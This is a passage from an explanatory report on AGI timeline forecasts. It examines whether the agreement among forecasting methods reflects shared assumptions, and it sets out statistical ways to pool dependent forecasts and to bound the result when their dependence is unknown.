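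Kokotajlo says he guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied, and he described the three answers as independent. The group says it did its best not to look at results while setting parameters, but may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Eli Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

A forecaster who never looks at a result can still bring the same expectation, such as that AI is improving very fast, to all three methods. Forecasters also influence each other's guesses. Kokotajlo's reading of the surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but he chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

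The closeness of the dates is also a reason to suspect dependence. According to the commenter who quoted the model's website, Kokotajlo's uplift method in the full model has a median of October 2027 and an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. If three methods had independent errors of about that size, their earliest and latest medians would typically be about three years apart, but Kokotajlo wrote that the methods gave "basically the same answer". The agreement could be luck, or the three methods may share most of the uncertainty in that wide interval through the model.

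Kokotajlo found further support in a fourth method. The group estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed described in its scenario *AI 2027*. At 75%, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. But this method takes the time from April 2025 to the scenario's own date, the beginning of 2027, and divides it by the estimated speed, so any speed between 50% and 100% gives a date before the end of 2028. The method does test whether events have kept pace with the scenario, since a speed of 20% would have pushed the date to the end of 2033. It can't show whether the scenario was right about how much progress automated coding would require.

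The forecasters gave this evidence modest weight. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident and moved his date one month earlier. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its probability of automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Small adjustments like Kokotajlo's seem reasonable because the agreement addresses a weakness of the time-horizon method but does not test the shared model.

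### A shift across "independent methods"

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) relied on a different kind of agreement in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from RAND, an American policy research organisation. They reviewed expert surveys, forecasting platforms and compute-based models, and observed that all three had moved towards earlier dates for AGI. For example, Metaculus's median went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They argued that the consistency of this shift "across independent methods strengthens the signal", and added that all the methods have significant limitations.

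They themselves give several reasons to doubt the independence. They describe compute-based forecasting as a young field with few independent models and modellers. They warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. They also recommend building models with different structures to find out whether the apparent convergence reflects "genuine signal or shared blind spots". If that question is still open, the convergence can't yet count as several independent confirmations.

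Investment is a clear example of the problem. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing most in AI often make the boldest predictions about it, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other rather than providing independent confirmation. A company may also spend heavily only because it fears falling behind a competitor. Yet Sarma and colleagues give capital investment their highest rating for robustness, which they say reflects a signal's consistency and independence. Their conclusion also lists investment with surveys, markets and models as pointing to earlier dates.

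They also cite an "independent European policy assessment", which reviewed the same evidence and concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Their reference list shows that RAND published this assessment too. It has different authors, so it may be a separate judgment, but it adds no new evidence. Similarly, they note that forecasts moved earlier under several definitions of AGI, but the two survey figures they give for this come from the same pair of surveys.

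Sarma and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the gap between optimistic and pessimistic forecasts has narrowed, but growing reliance on the same few sources would also narrow it.

Still, the shift to earlier dates has some value as evidence. People may have overreacted to impressive chatbots, which could explain the earlier dates in surveys and on Metaculus. Overreaction explains the compute-based models less well, because their dates moved partly when measured growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency exceeded the original assumptions. Excitement may have increased spending on computing power, but the extra chips still bring AGI closer if computing power is what developers lack.

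Another rival explanation is habit. Sarma and colleagues cite research suggesting that forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. The 2023 survey's median of 2047 fits that pattern, at 24 years ahead. But the previous year's median was 38 years ahead. If forecasters were following a constant habit, the date would have moved one year later between the two surveys, but it moved 13 years earlier.

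The shift is therefore good evidence that inputs to AI progress grew faster than many people had expected, but weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues similarly rate the direction of the shift as highly robust and the robustness of specific dates as low. They advise governments to prepare for a range of outcomes rather than plan around one year.

### A test for readers

When several forecasts agree, a reader can trace their inputs to find the assumptions they share. For each one, she can ask whether the forecasts would still have agreed if it were false. Their agreement is evidence for the assumption if they would have disagreed; otherwise, she needs other evidence for it.

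| Agreement | Suppose this is false | Would the sources still have agreed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's three methods | METR's tasks are a good guide to real software work | Probably not, because revenue doesn't depend on them |
| AI Futures Project's three methods | Computing power will grow as projected | Yes, because all three use the same projection |
| AI Futures Project's three methods | A single measure, effective compute, determines what AI can do | Yes, because the shared model is built on it |
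| The shift that Sarma and colleagues describe | Survey respondents judge progress soberly | Partly, because measured inputs also moved the models |
| The shift that Sarma and colleagues describe | Present methods can lead to AGI | Probably, because computing power and benchmark scores would have risen anyway |

Forecasters sometimes point out such assumptions themselves. The AI Futures Project writes that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". It also states that its forecasts are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slowed development, all three dates would be too early, but the conditional forecasts would not be wrong.

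The test also helps in choosing what evidence to look for next. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that speeding up programmers shows that AI could work without them. Kokotajlo's uplift figures could keep rising whether or not it can. The reader suggested checking whether small companies that successfully ship software have anyone with coding experience. If AI is learning to work without programmers, more of these companies should have no one with that experience. If AI only makes programmers faster, the companies should still need them.

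To judge whether present methods can lead to AGI, Sarma and colleagues propose watching how systems trained with far more computing power handle problems unlike those in their training data. People on both sides of the dispute expect scores on familiar benchmarks to keep rising, so another rise would do little to settle it. They disagree about unfamiliar problems, where sceptics expect performance to level off or remain unreliable.

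## How should dependent forecasts be combined?

Once a forecaster has worked out what her sources share, she still has to combine their forecasts into a single distribution. The pooling rule she chooses affects how certain the result looks. For the same five forecasts, one common rule can give more than twice as much uncertainty as another.

### Four answers from five forecasts

Suppose five sources each give a normal distribution for the year AGI arrives. Their medians are 2032, 2034, 2036, 2038 and 2040, and each has a standard deviation of 10 years. Real forecasts are skewed and don't put probability on years that have already passed, but normal distributions keep the arithmetic simple. The four rules below all give a pooled median of 2036. The last column assumes the true correlation between the sources' errors is 0.6.

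| Pooling rule | Standard deviation (years) | Chance that AGI arrives after 2050 | How often a 90% interval would contain the true date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 10.4 | 8.9% | 96% |
| Average the quantiles | 10 | 8.1% | 95% |
| Treat the errors as correlated at 0.6 | 8.2 | 4.5% | 90% |
| Multiply the distributions | 4.5 | 0.1% | 63% |

To average probabilities, the forecaster averages the five sources' probabilities that AGI will have arrived by each year. This treats the five distributions as alternatives, one of which is right. Wang and colleagues give the variance of the result as the average of the sources' variances plus the variance of their medians, here 100 + 8, so disagreement between the sources widens the pooled forecast.

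A quantile is the date by which a source gives AGI a stated chance of arriving, so the median is the 50% quantile. Averaging the five sources' 10% quantiles, then their 20% quantiles and so on, gives a distribution centred on 2036 with the same shape and width as the originals, so its width doesn't reflect the disagreement between the medians. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) includes a proof that averaging quantiles never gives a larger variance than averaging probabilities with the same weights.

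The third rule uses the earlier formula for correlated errors. It applies only when the forecaster knows the correlation, trusts the sources' stated standard deviations and has no relevant information of her own.

Multiplying the five probability curves and rescaling the result to add up to 100% is the same calculation with a correlation of zero. It is right only if each source contributes entirely separate evidence, which seems unlikely here. Independent sources with standard deviations of 10 years would produce medians this close together less than 2% of the time. A correlation of 0.9 would fit the observed spread better, and would give a pooled standard deviation of 9.6 years. But five medians can't establish the correlation, because the sources may also have overstated their uncertainty.

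The first two rules barely differ here, but they can differ greatly when sources disagree more. Suppose one team thinks present methods are enough for AGI and expects it around 2030, with a standard deviation of 3 years. Another team thinks they aren't enough and expects it around 2060, with a standard deviation of 10 years. Averaging their probabilities gives two peaks and a 7% chance that AGI arrives in the 2040s. Averaging their quantiles gives one peak in 2045 and a 56% chance that it arrives in the 2040s, even though neither team considers that decade likely. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates the same contrast with two well-separated normal distributions. Averaging probabilities makes more sense when sources disagree about a yes-or-no premise, while averaging quantiles makes more sense when they have measured the same thing with different errors.

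Averaging quantiles also works badly when a source gives some chance of "never". If one of five sources gives "never" a 24% chance and the others give it none, averaging probabilities gives it about 5%, but averaging quantiles gives it the full 24%. This is because "never" is treated as an infinitely late date, and any average that includes an infinite date is infinite.

Wang and colleagues report that averaging probabilities can produce a forecast that is too wide even when the sources are well calibrated, but that the extra width can help when the sources are overconfident. It may not help enough if the sources also agree closely. For example, if the five sources had claimed standard deviations of 5 years when their errors really had a standard deviation of 10, averaging their probabilities would give a standard deviation of 5.7 years, while the correct figure would still be 8.2.

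Statisticians have proposed compromises. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) describes a family of rules that fall between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) discusses narrowing or widening every source's distribution by the same factor before averaging the probabilities. A factor of 0.77 would give 8.2 years in the example. But a forecaster without a record of past forecasts has little basis for choosing that factor.

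### One vote per cluster

Several forecasts with the same origin can dominate the combined forecast. Suppose the sources that gave 2032, 2034 and 2036 all extend METR's time horizons, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The sources that gave 2038 and 2040 are independent of those three and of each other. The forecaster can first average the three related forecasts, which gives 2034, and then average that with 2038 and 2040. This moves the pooled median from 2036 to 2037 and reduces the standard deviation of its error from 6.4 to 5.7 years. The best possible weights would reduce the standard deviation almost no further.

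Giving each cluster one vote can also waste information. If the three related forecasts had an error correlation below about 0.36, a simple average of all five would be more accurate. A shared dataset is therefore not enough reason to merge two forecasts if most of their uncertainty comes from other sources.

The result also depends on how the forecaster groups the forecasts. If she judged the 2032 forecast different enough to count separately, the pooled median would move back by about a year. She should try more than one reasonable grouping and report how much the result changes.

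Wang and colleagues describe a method from Aiolfi and Timmermann (2006), who grouped forecasts by their past accuracy, averaged within each group and then weighted the groups. Before averaging, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020) removed models that did worse than a simple benchmark and excluded pairs with highly correlated errors. AGI forecasts have no record of errors, so an analyst would have to group them by what she knows of their origins. In Epoch AI's 2023 review, for example, Cotra's model and the two forecasts that drew on it could together count as one forecast.

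### Weights from an error-covariance matrix

A covariance matrix makes it possible to treat each pair of sources differently. It is a table with each source's error variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The weights that minimise the variance of the combined forecast are:

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

Here Σ is the matrix and 1 is a column of ones. The forecaster inverts the matrix, adds up each row and rescales the totals to sum to 1. In the cluster example, each of the three related forecasts gets a weight of 12% and each of the others gets 33%. Giving each cluster one vote is thus a rough form of covariance weighting that doesn't require every entry in the matrix.

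If all the sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, the best weights are equal, and the correlation affects only the width of the combined distribution. A forecaster can therefore be right to use a simple average but still badly misjudge its uncertainty.

To weight five sources by their error variances and covariances, a forecaster has to estimate 15 values, and for ten sources, 55. In practice, simple averages tend to beat weights that should be better in theory, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that the estimated variances and covariances contain errors. Wang and colleagues cite the M4 forecasting competition, which covered 100,000 data series and where an equal-weight combination came third for the yearly series.

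The possible gains from unequal weights are also often small. Graham Elliott showed in 2011 that the improvement from the best possible weights over equal ones may be too small to offset the error in estimating them. In the cluster example, that improvement is at most 0.7 years. Researchers still disagree about why estimated weights often fail to beat equal ones. Zischke and colleagues argued in 2022 that, with enough data, the variation in a combination's performance comes from estimating the individual models rather than the weights.

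In 1986, Clemen and Winkler proposed a compromise in which the forecaster guesses the matrix, decides how many past observations her guess is worth, and combines it with the data. If she treats the guess as worth ten observations and has five real ones, the guess gets two-thirds of the weight. For AGI, she has no real observations, so the formula returns her guess. Writing it down still lets critics see which sources she thinks are related and how strongly.

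### Counting the evidence that sources share

A forecaster can sometimes estimate how correlated her sources' forecasts are from what the sources have read. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how a decision maker should combine the opinions of experts who are dependent because they share information.

In a simple case, two experts each average ten equally reliable and independent pieces of evidence, six of which they share. Their errors then have a correlation of 6/10, or 0.6. More generally, the correlation is the number of shared pieces divided by the number each expert has, so it can be calculated before the outcome is known.

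If one expert has seen everything the other has and more, the less informed expert's forecast should get no weight. Suppose Ben has ten pieces of evidence and Ann has only five of those ten. Averaging their forecasts gives a variance 25% higher than using Ben's alone, because it counts Ann's five pieces twice.

Counting the evidence that experts share gives a starting value for the correlation. The forecaster can then adjust that value, because real evidence comes in unequal pieces, and experts can interpret the same piece differently or make the same mistake without a common source.

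### Forecasters who have already averaged each other

A forecaster's sources may already have combined their forecasts with each other's. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2026) models this as a network. Each expert sees the forecasts of the people she is connected to, averages them with her own and reports the result. A decision maker who doesn't know about the network then averages the reports.

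Suppose three experts, Ann, Ben and Carla, initially forecast 2031, 2035 and 2033. Ann and Carla each talk to Ben but not to each other. Each expert then averages their own date with the dates they heard, so Ann and Ben now report 2033 and Carla reports 2034. The average forecast has moved only from 2033 to 2033.3, but the range has shrunk from four years to one. The experts appear to agree much more, although nobody has found any new evidence.

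If n equally accurate experts have errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ before they talk, the variance of the final average is:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)Q]

Q is the sum of the squared final weights of the original forecasts. If every expert has the same number of connections, each original forecast keeps a weight of 1/n. The formula is then the same as for experts who never talked, so talking does not make the average worse.

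The loss is largest when one expert is connected to everyone and the others are connected only to her. With ten experts arranged like this, the central one's original forecast gets 46% of the final weight and each of the others gets 6%. Fernandes calculated how much this increases the variance of the final average:

| Original error correlation | 10 experts | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41% | 91% |
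| 0.5 | 13% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 6% |

The increase is small when correlation is high because averaging then does little to reduce the standard deviation anyway. For five sources with a standard deviation of 10 years and a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation of the average would rise only from 8.2 to 8.4 years. The false impression of agreement is a bigger problem, because the less connected experts' dates end up half as far apart as before.

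An analyst who knows who averaged with whom can sometimes recover the original forecasts. In the example, the three reports of 2033, 2033 and 2034 are consistent only with original dates of 2031, 2035 and 2033. AI forecasters don't follow such a simple rule, so it is more practical to ask each for the date she would have given before seeing anyone else's. A forecaster who can't say can at least avoid treating her agreement with a widely read forecast as separate support for it.

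### One draw for every model

If the forecaster can run the models herself, she can simulate them jointly instead of guessing many of the correlations. In each run, she draws one value for each shared parameter, uses it in every model that contains that parameter, and draws the models' separate parameters independently. She then averages the dates the models produce. After thousands of runs, the spread of these averages shows how uncertain the combined forecast is.

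The three invented teams from the start of the report estimated the gap in effective compute at 4, 6 and 8 orders of magnitude. Suppose those estimates are fixed and growth is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1 order of magnitude a year.

| | Average when every model gets the same growth rate | Average when each model draws its own |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wait | 9 years | 9 years |
| Standard deviation | 3 years | 1.8 years |
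| Chance of a 12-year wait | 50% | 12.5% |

If the growth rate is drawn separately for each model, the average is 12 years only when all three models get the slow rate. Most runs use slow growth in one model and fast growth in another, although the world can have only one growth rate.

Each draw also uses the same value of a shared parameter in every step that depends on it, so the forecaster doesn't have to work out separately whether the parameter's effects add to the uncertainty or cancel it.

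She does have to average the models' dates within each run. If she picks one model at random in each run, she gets the same distribution as she would by averaging the models' probabilities, whether or not the models shared their draws. Picking at random would be the right method if she thought one model was correct and didn't know which. Averaging within each run treats the models as imperfect measurements of the same date.

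A shared parameter must also have the same definition in every model. One team's "algorithmic progress" may include better training data while another's leaves it out, so giving both models the same number would introduce an error. If several teams have measured growth separately, the forecaster should combine their measurements into one distribution and then draw from that. She can't rerun a survey or a platform's median with the drawn values, so she still has to estimate how correlated their forecasts are with the models' forecasts. She also can't vary a premise that none of the models includes as a parameter.

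### When the shared premise may be false

Suppose the pooled models give AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035, but they all assume that present methods will get there with enough effective compute. The forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that this premise is false. If it is, she would give AGI only a 15% chance by 2035. Her overall probability is:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.535, or 53.5%

The formula comes from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which is about claims that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, such as the claim that a particle accelerator won't destroy the Earth. If the reported risk is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument behind it is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

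Ord and colleagues note that the correction usually matters little for moderate probabilities. That holds when serious flaws are rare, but a 30% chance that the premise is false is large enough to matter. The correction equals that chance multiplied by the difference between the two conditional estimates, which here is 0.3 × 55 = 16.5 percentage points. The table shows how the answer changes with her two judgments.

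| Chance that the premise is false | 5% chance by 2035 if false | 15% chance by 2035 if false | 40% chance by 2035 if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 67% |
| 30% | 50.5% | 53.5% | 61% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 42.5% | 55% |

These numbers are subjective, but leaving out the correction means assuming that the premise is certain or that its failure would make no difference. A rough estimate is easier to defend than either assumption.

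Sceptical forecasts should also be adjusted for the chance that a shared assumption is wrong. Suppose several models put the probability of AGI by 2035 at 2% because they all rely on the assumption that it requires discoveries nobody has made. If there is a 30% chance that this assumption is false, and a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 in that case, the overall probability is 16.4%. Even modest doubt about the argument can raise a very low probability by a large factor, because the chance that the argument is wrong may be much larger than the original forecast.

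Ord and colleagues also suggest dividing an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. A forecaster might be 80% confident that enough effective compute would produce AGI, 90% confident that, if so, the models represent this adequately, and 97% confident that the calculations are correct. Multiplying these gives about a 70% chance that the argument is sound. The third figure shouldn't be 100% because calculations can contain mistakes, such as the coding error in the *AI 2027* simulation.

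Adding more models with the same premise doesn't reduce the 30% chance that the premise fails. If the forecaster mistakenly treated five such models as independent, each with a 30% chance of failure, she would put the chance of all five failing at 0.2%. An argument that doesn't need the premise is more useful. In the accelerator debate, physicists argued that any tiny black holes would quickly decay. They then argued that even if this was wrong, black holes stable enough to be dangerous would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

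### When an average is too timid

Averaging can also make a forecast less confident than it should be. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) gives the example of a patient with two test results. One doctor sees only the scan and puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Another sees only the blood test and also says 90%. The average is 90%, but someone who had seen both results would be more confident than that.

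If two tests give separate evidence and each puts the probability that a patient is healthy at 90%, the combined probability depends on the base rate, the probability before either test. If half of such patients are healthy, the combined probability is about 99%. If 80% are healthy, it is 95%. If 95% are healthy, each report lowers the probability, and the two together imply only 81%. Pushing every average away from 50% would raise the average in this last case, when it should be lowered.

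Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that an average of well-calibrated probabilities is underconfident when the forecasters have different information. Extremizing corrects this by pushing the pooled probability towards 0 or 1. They did it by passing the average through a curve fitted to past outcomes.

Satopää explains the problem by splitting the information behind each forecast into shared and private parts. Suppose Ann and Ben start with the same estimate of when AGI will arrive. Their shared evidence supports a date four years earlier. Ann's private evidence supports moving the date another two years earlier, and Ben's supports another six. Ann therefore moves her date six years earlier and Ben moves his ten. Their average moves eight years, but all the evidence together supports twelve, because averaging keeps the full effect of the shared evidence and halves the effect of the private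 evidence.

In this example, the average counts shared information too much, as forecasters often say, but only relative to the private information. Satopää's remedy is therefore to move the average further from the starting estimate, even though this gives the shared evidence too much weight. A decision maker who sees only the final forecasts cannot increase the weight on the private information alone.

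He contrasts the crowd that guessed the weight of an ox in 1906 with the forecasters in the Good Judgment Project. The people in the 1906 crowd had all seen the same animal, so they had little private information that averaging could lose. The Good Judgment Project asked thousands of people about elections, conflicts and economic events, and different people knew different things about them. Pushing the project's average probabilities away from 50% made them significantly more accurate.

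*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows how shared information changes the correction. In one example, two analysts estimate whether a borrower will default. Each starts at 50% and looks at two past loans. An analyst who sees two defaults says 75%, and one who sees one default says 50%. If the first analyst says 75%, the best combined forecast depends on whether they looked at any of the same loans.

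| Second analyst's forecast | Simple average | Best forecast if all four loans are different | Best forecast if they share one loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 67% | 60% |

When the loans are all different, the average is not extreme enough in either row. When the analysts share one loan, the average is still not extreme enough in the first row, but by less, and it is too extreme in the second. If both analysts had looked at the same two loans and said 75%, the correct combined forecast would be 75%.

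Lichtendahl and colleagues derived a rule for combining forecasts from k similar experts, in which the weights on the forecasts, after a change of scale, add up to k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]. This is the formula for the effective number of sources, but here ρ is the correlation between the experts' information rather than their errors. The total is above 1 unless the experts have identical information. A negative weight on the base rate balances this and removes the repeated influence of that shared starting estimate.

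They tested their approach on about a million home loans and 73,000 used cars, and found it more accurate than several standard methods. That many outcomes are enough to estimate how far to push the average. AI forecasters have no comparable set of outcomes for AGI and no agreed base rate. The case for extremizing is strongest when the forecasters have good records on similar questions and clearly different information. An analyst of chip supply and a researcher testing unreleased systems might qualify, but five teams extending the same benchmark trend would not.

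### The order of the corrections

Forecasters should extremize before they correct for a doubtful premise. Suppose the models that gave a 70% probability of AGI by 2035 use substantially different evidence, so the forecaster raises their pooled probability to 80%. That figure still assumes that present methods are enough. She still gives a 30% chance that they aren't, so her overall probability rises from 53.5% to 60.5%. Even if the models' separate evidence justified a pooled probability of 100%, her overall probability would be 74.5%.

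She also has to check which sources have already allowed for the premise being false. Suppose the users of a forecasting platform give AGI a 45% chance by 2035, and they have already allowed for this. If she gives the platform and the models equal weight, she should first correct the models' forecast from 70% to 53.5%, then average it with the platform's 45% to get 49%. If she averaged 70% with 45% and then applied the correction, she would get 45%, which is too low because it counts the platform users' doubt twice.

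## What can be said when the dependence is unknown?

To combine dependent forecasts, a forecaster has to know or guess their correlation. If she has no basis for a guess, she can still calculate limits on the result that hold whatever the dependence is. These limits are sometimes narrow enough to settle a decision. When they aren't, she can use them to choose which correlation to investigate.

### All of these, or at least one of these

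Suppose a forecast needs five inputs, and each has an interval with a 90% chance of containing the truth. If no two intervals ever miss together, their 10% chances of missing add up to 50%, so all five are right only 50% of the time. If they always miss together, all five are right 90% of the time. Whatever the dependence, the chance that all five are right must lie between these limits, and it is 59% if the inputs are independent.

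For n events with probabilities a₁ to aₙ, the limits are:

- chance that all happen: at least a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 1), or zero if that is negative, and at most the smallest a
- chance that at least one happens: at least the largest a, and at most a₁ + … + aₙ, or 1 if that is smaller

The upper limit for "at least one" comes from adding the separate chances, which counts any overlap more than once and so can't give too low a total. Applying the same rule to the chances that each event doesn't happen gives the lower limit for "all". The other two limits hold because the chance that all the events happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, and the chance that at least one happens can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) traces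 one of these formulas to George Boole in 1854 and credits Maurice Fréchet with proving in 1935 that no narrower limits are possible without information about the dependence.

Allowing for any possible dependence can require only slightly wider intervals than assuming independence. If the forecaster wants a guaranteed 90% chance that all five intervals are right, she can use 98% intervals, because the chance that at least one misses is then at most five times 2%, or 10%. If she knew that the inputs were independent, she would still need 97.9% intervals.

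Assuming independence is much more dangerous when estimating the chance that models fail together. If five models each have a 10% chance of giving a date more than a decade too early, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 100,000 under independence, but it could be anywhere from zero to 10% (the Fréchet limits) when the dependence is unknown.

Knowing the direction of the dependence helps. If learning that some of the intervals are right never makes the next one less likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is between 59% and 90%. The forecaster can also estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier inputs were right. If she says 90%, then 92%, 94%, 95% and 96%, she can multiply these to get 71% without assuming independence. She still has to judge the dependence, but her critics can see what she assumed.

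These limits assume that the individual probabilities are correct. If the 90% intervals contain the true value only 75% of the time, the chance that all five are right could be anywhere from zero to 75%.

### Why perfect correlation is not the worst case

The chance that two events both happen fully describes how they depend on each other. But two quantities can depend on each other in infinitely many ways, and a correlation summarises only part of the relationship.

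Suppose a data centre has to wait for planning permission and then for a grid connection. Each delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 years. The developer wants the 90th percentile of the total delay, which is the length with a 10% chance of being exceeded. If the delays are independent, the 90th percentile is 15.5 years. If they are perfectly correlated, they are always equal. Each then exceeds 9 years in the same 10% of cases, so the 90th percentile of the total is 18 years.

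Perfect correlation gives the total its largest possible variance, but it doesn't always give the worst 90th percentile. Suppose both delays run over 9 years in the same tenth of cases, and within those cases longer planning delays go with shorter grid delays. A planning delay of 10 years is paired with a grid delay of 9, and 9.8 with 9.2, so every total in that tenth is 19 years. This gives a 10% chance of waiting 19 years, compared with a 5% chance of waiting at least that long under perfect correlation.

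The 90th percentile of the total delay can't exceed 19 years, however the two delays depend on each other. Each delay averages 9.5 years over its longest tenth of cases, so the total can't average more than 19 years over any tenth of cases.

The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov asked what limits apply to a sum when the dependence is unknown, and Makarov found them in 1981. One can derive them from the Fréchet limits. To bound the chance that the total is at most z, split z into two parts, x and y:

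P(X ≤ x) + P(Y ≤ y) − 1 ≤ P(X + Y ≤ z) ≤ P(X ≤ x) + P(Y ≤ y)

If z years is split into two parts, x and y, the total delay is at most z whenever the first delay is at most x and the second is at most y. By Fréchet's lower limit, the chance that both conditions hold is at least the sum of their separate chances minus 1, so the chance that the total is at most z is at least that high. It is also no higher than the sum of the two chances, because the total can't be z or less if both delays exceed their parts. Makarov's bounds use the splits that give the tightest limits. For a total of 19 years split equally, each delay has a 95% chance of being at most 9.5 years, so the chance that the total is at most 19 years is at least 0.95 + 0.95 − 1, or 90%.

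| What the developer assumes | Median total (years) | 90th percentile of the total (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly opposed delays | 10 | 10 |
| Independent delays | 10 | 15.5 |
| Perfectly correlated delays | 10 | 18 |
| Positive dependence of unknown form | 5.9 to 14.1 | 13.7 to 18.97 |
| Nothing | 5 to 15 | 9 to 19 |

Positive dependence here means that the two delays are at least as likely to be short together as if they were independent, whatever cutoffs define "short". Knowing that the dependence is positive raises the lower limit on the 90th percentile by nearly five years but hardly changes the upper limit.

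Many analysts test a model by varying the correlation from −1 to 1, but this doesn't cover every possible dependence. In the first three rows, the median stays at 10 years, although other kinds of dependence could put it anywhere from 5 to 15. Ferson and colleagues include this kind of test in a list of myths about dependence. They also found that knowing the correlation to be zero barely narrowed the limits, and didn't narrow them at all in the tails. In the data centre example, there can still be a 10% chance of a 19-year wait when the correlation is zero, if the shorter delays tend to offset each other.

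*Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) notes that no single form of dependence reaches the limits at every value. For example, the median can rise to 15 years only if the longer half of the totals are all exactly 15, which rules out a 19-year wait. A curve drawn through the worst limit at every percentile is therefore more pessimistic than any possible forecast.

The upper and lower limits form a pair of curves called a probability box. Probability bounds analysis carries these boxes through a calculation one step at a time. The inputs can also be boxes if the forecaster is unsure of their distributions. She can assume independence where she has good reason to and make no assumption elsewhere, so one unknown relationship doesn't force her to use worst-case limits throughout.

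### More than two risks

Banks and insurers face the same problem when they add up losses from loans, investments and natural disasters. They often set aside enough capital to cover the Value at Risk, a high percentile of the total loss. They may know a lot about each type of loss but little about how often severe losses coincide. *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances* (2016) calls this "dependence uncertainty" and distinguishes it from the risk that the individual distributions are wrong. *Risk Aggregation and Diversification* (2023) argues that correlations alone don't describe the combined risk correctly.

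With more than two losses, the exact limits are harder to find. Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf (2013), in *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation*, introduced the rearrangement algorithm, a numerical method for large portfolios. To estimate the worst-case 90th percentile of the total, an analyst gives each loss its own column and fills it with equally likely values from the worst tenth of that loss. She then reorders one column at a time, so that its largest values stand beside the smallest totals of the other columns. She repeats this until the row totals are as nearly equal as she can make them. The smallest row total then approximates the worst-case percentile.

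Suppose a table has a column for each of three delays, and each column contains the values 9.2, 9.5 and 9.8 years. If the columns are in the same order, the row totals are 27.6, 28.5 and 29.4. If they are rearranged so that each row contains one of each value, every total is 28.5. Embrechts's *Risk Aggregation* lists uniform and normal distributions among those that can be arranged so that the sum is always the same. This makes the worst case easy to calculate for five uniform delays of 0 to 10 years. The 90th percentile of their total is about 33 years if they are independent, 45 if they are perfectly correlated and 47.5 in the worst case.

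The same applies to the multiplied estimates in an AI forecast, since multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a forecaster multiplies future physical computation by the gain from better algorithms, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. The 95th percentile of effective compute is 15 times the central estimate if the errors are independent, 44 times if they are perfectly correlated, and 91 times under the worst possible dependence. Perfect correlation, which most people would call the cautious assumption, therefore understates the worst case by a factor of about two.

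### When the same evidence arrives twice

Engineers who design sensor networks have to combine estimates without knowing what information those estimates share. One drone might send its estimate of a target's position to a second, which combines it with its own reading and passes the result to a third. If the third sends its estimate back to the first, the first may treat its own reading as new evidence. Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, call this "rumor propagation" or double counting. Something similar happens when AI forecasters adjust their dates towards a platform's median and the platform's users then read the adjusted forecasts.

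In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection, which avoids double counting without requiring a record of who told whom. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of a single quantity, with error variances V₁ and V₂, the combined variance V and estimate x are:

1/V = ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂

x = V[ωx₁/V₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/V₂]

The analyst chooses ω between 0 and 1. If the estimates were independent, she would drop ω and 1 − ω from the formulas and count each source's evidence in full. With these weights, evidence that the sources share counts once in total instead of twice. To get the guarantee, she has to give too little weight to evidence that only one source has.

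Suppose one source gives 2036 for AGI with a standard deviation of 8 years, and another gives 2040 with a standard deviation of 10. With ω = 0.5, covariance intersection gives 2037.6 with a standard deviation of 8.83 years. Treating the sources as independent gives the same date but a standard deviation of only 6.2 years. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the combined estimate would have a standard deviation of 8.78 years, just under the 8.83 from covariance intersection.

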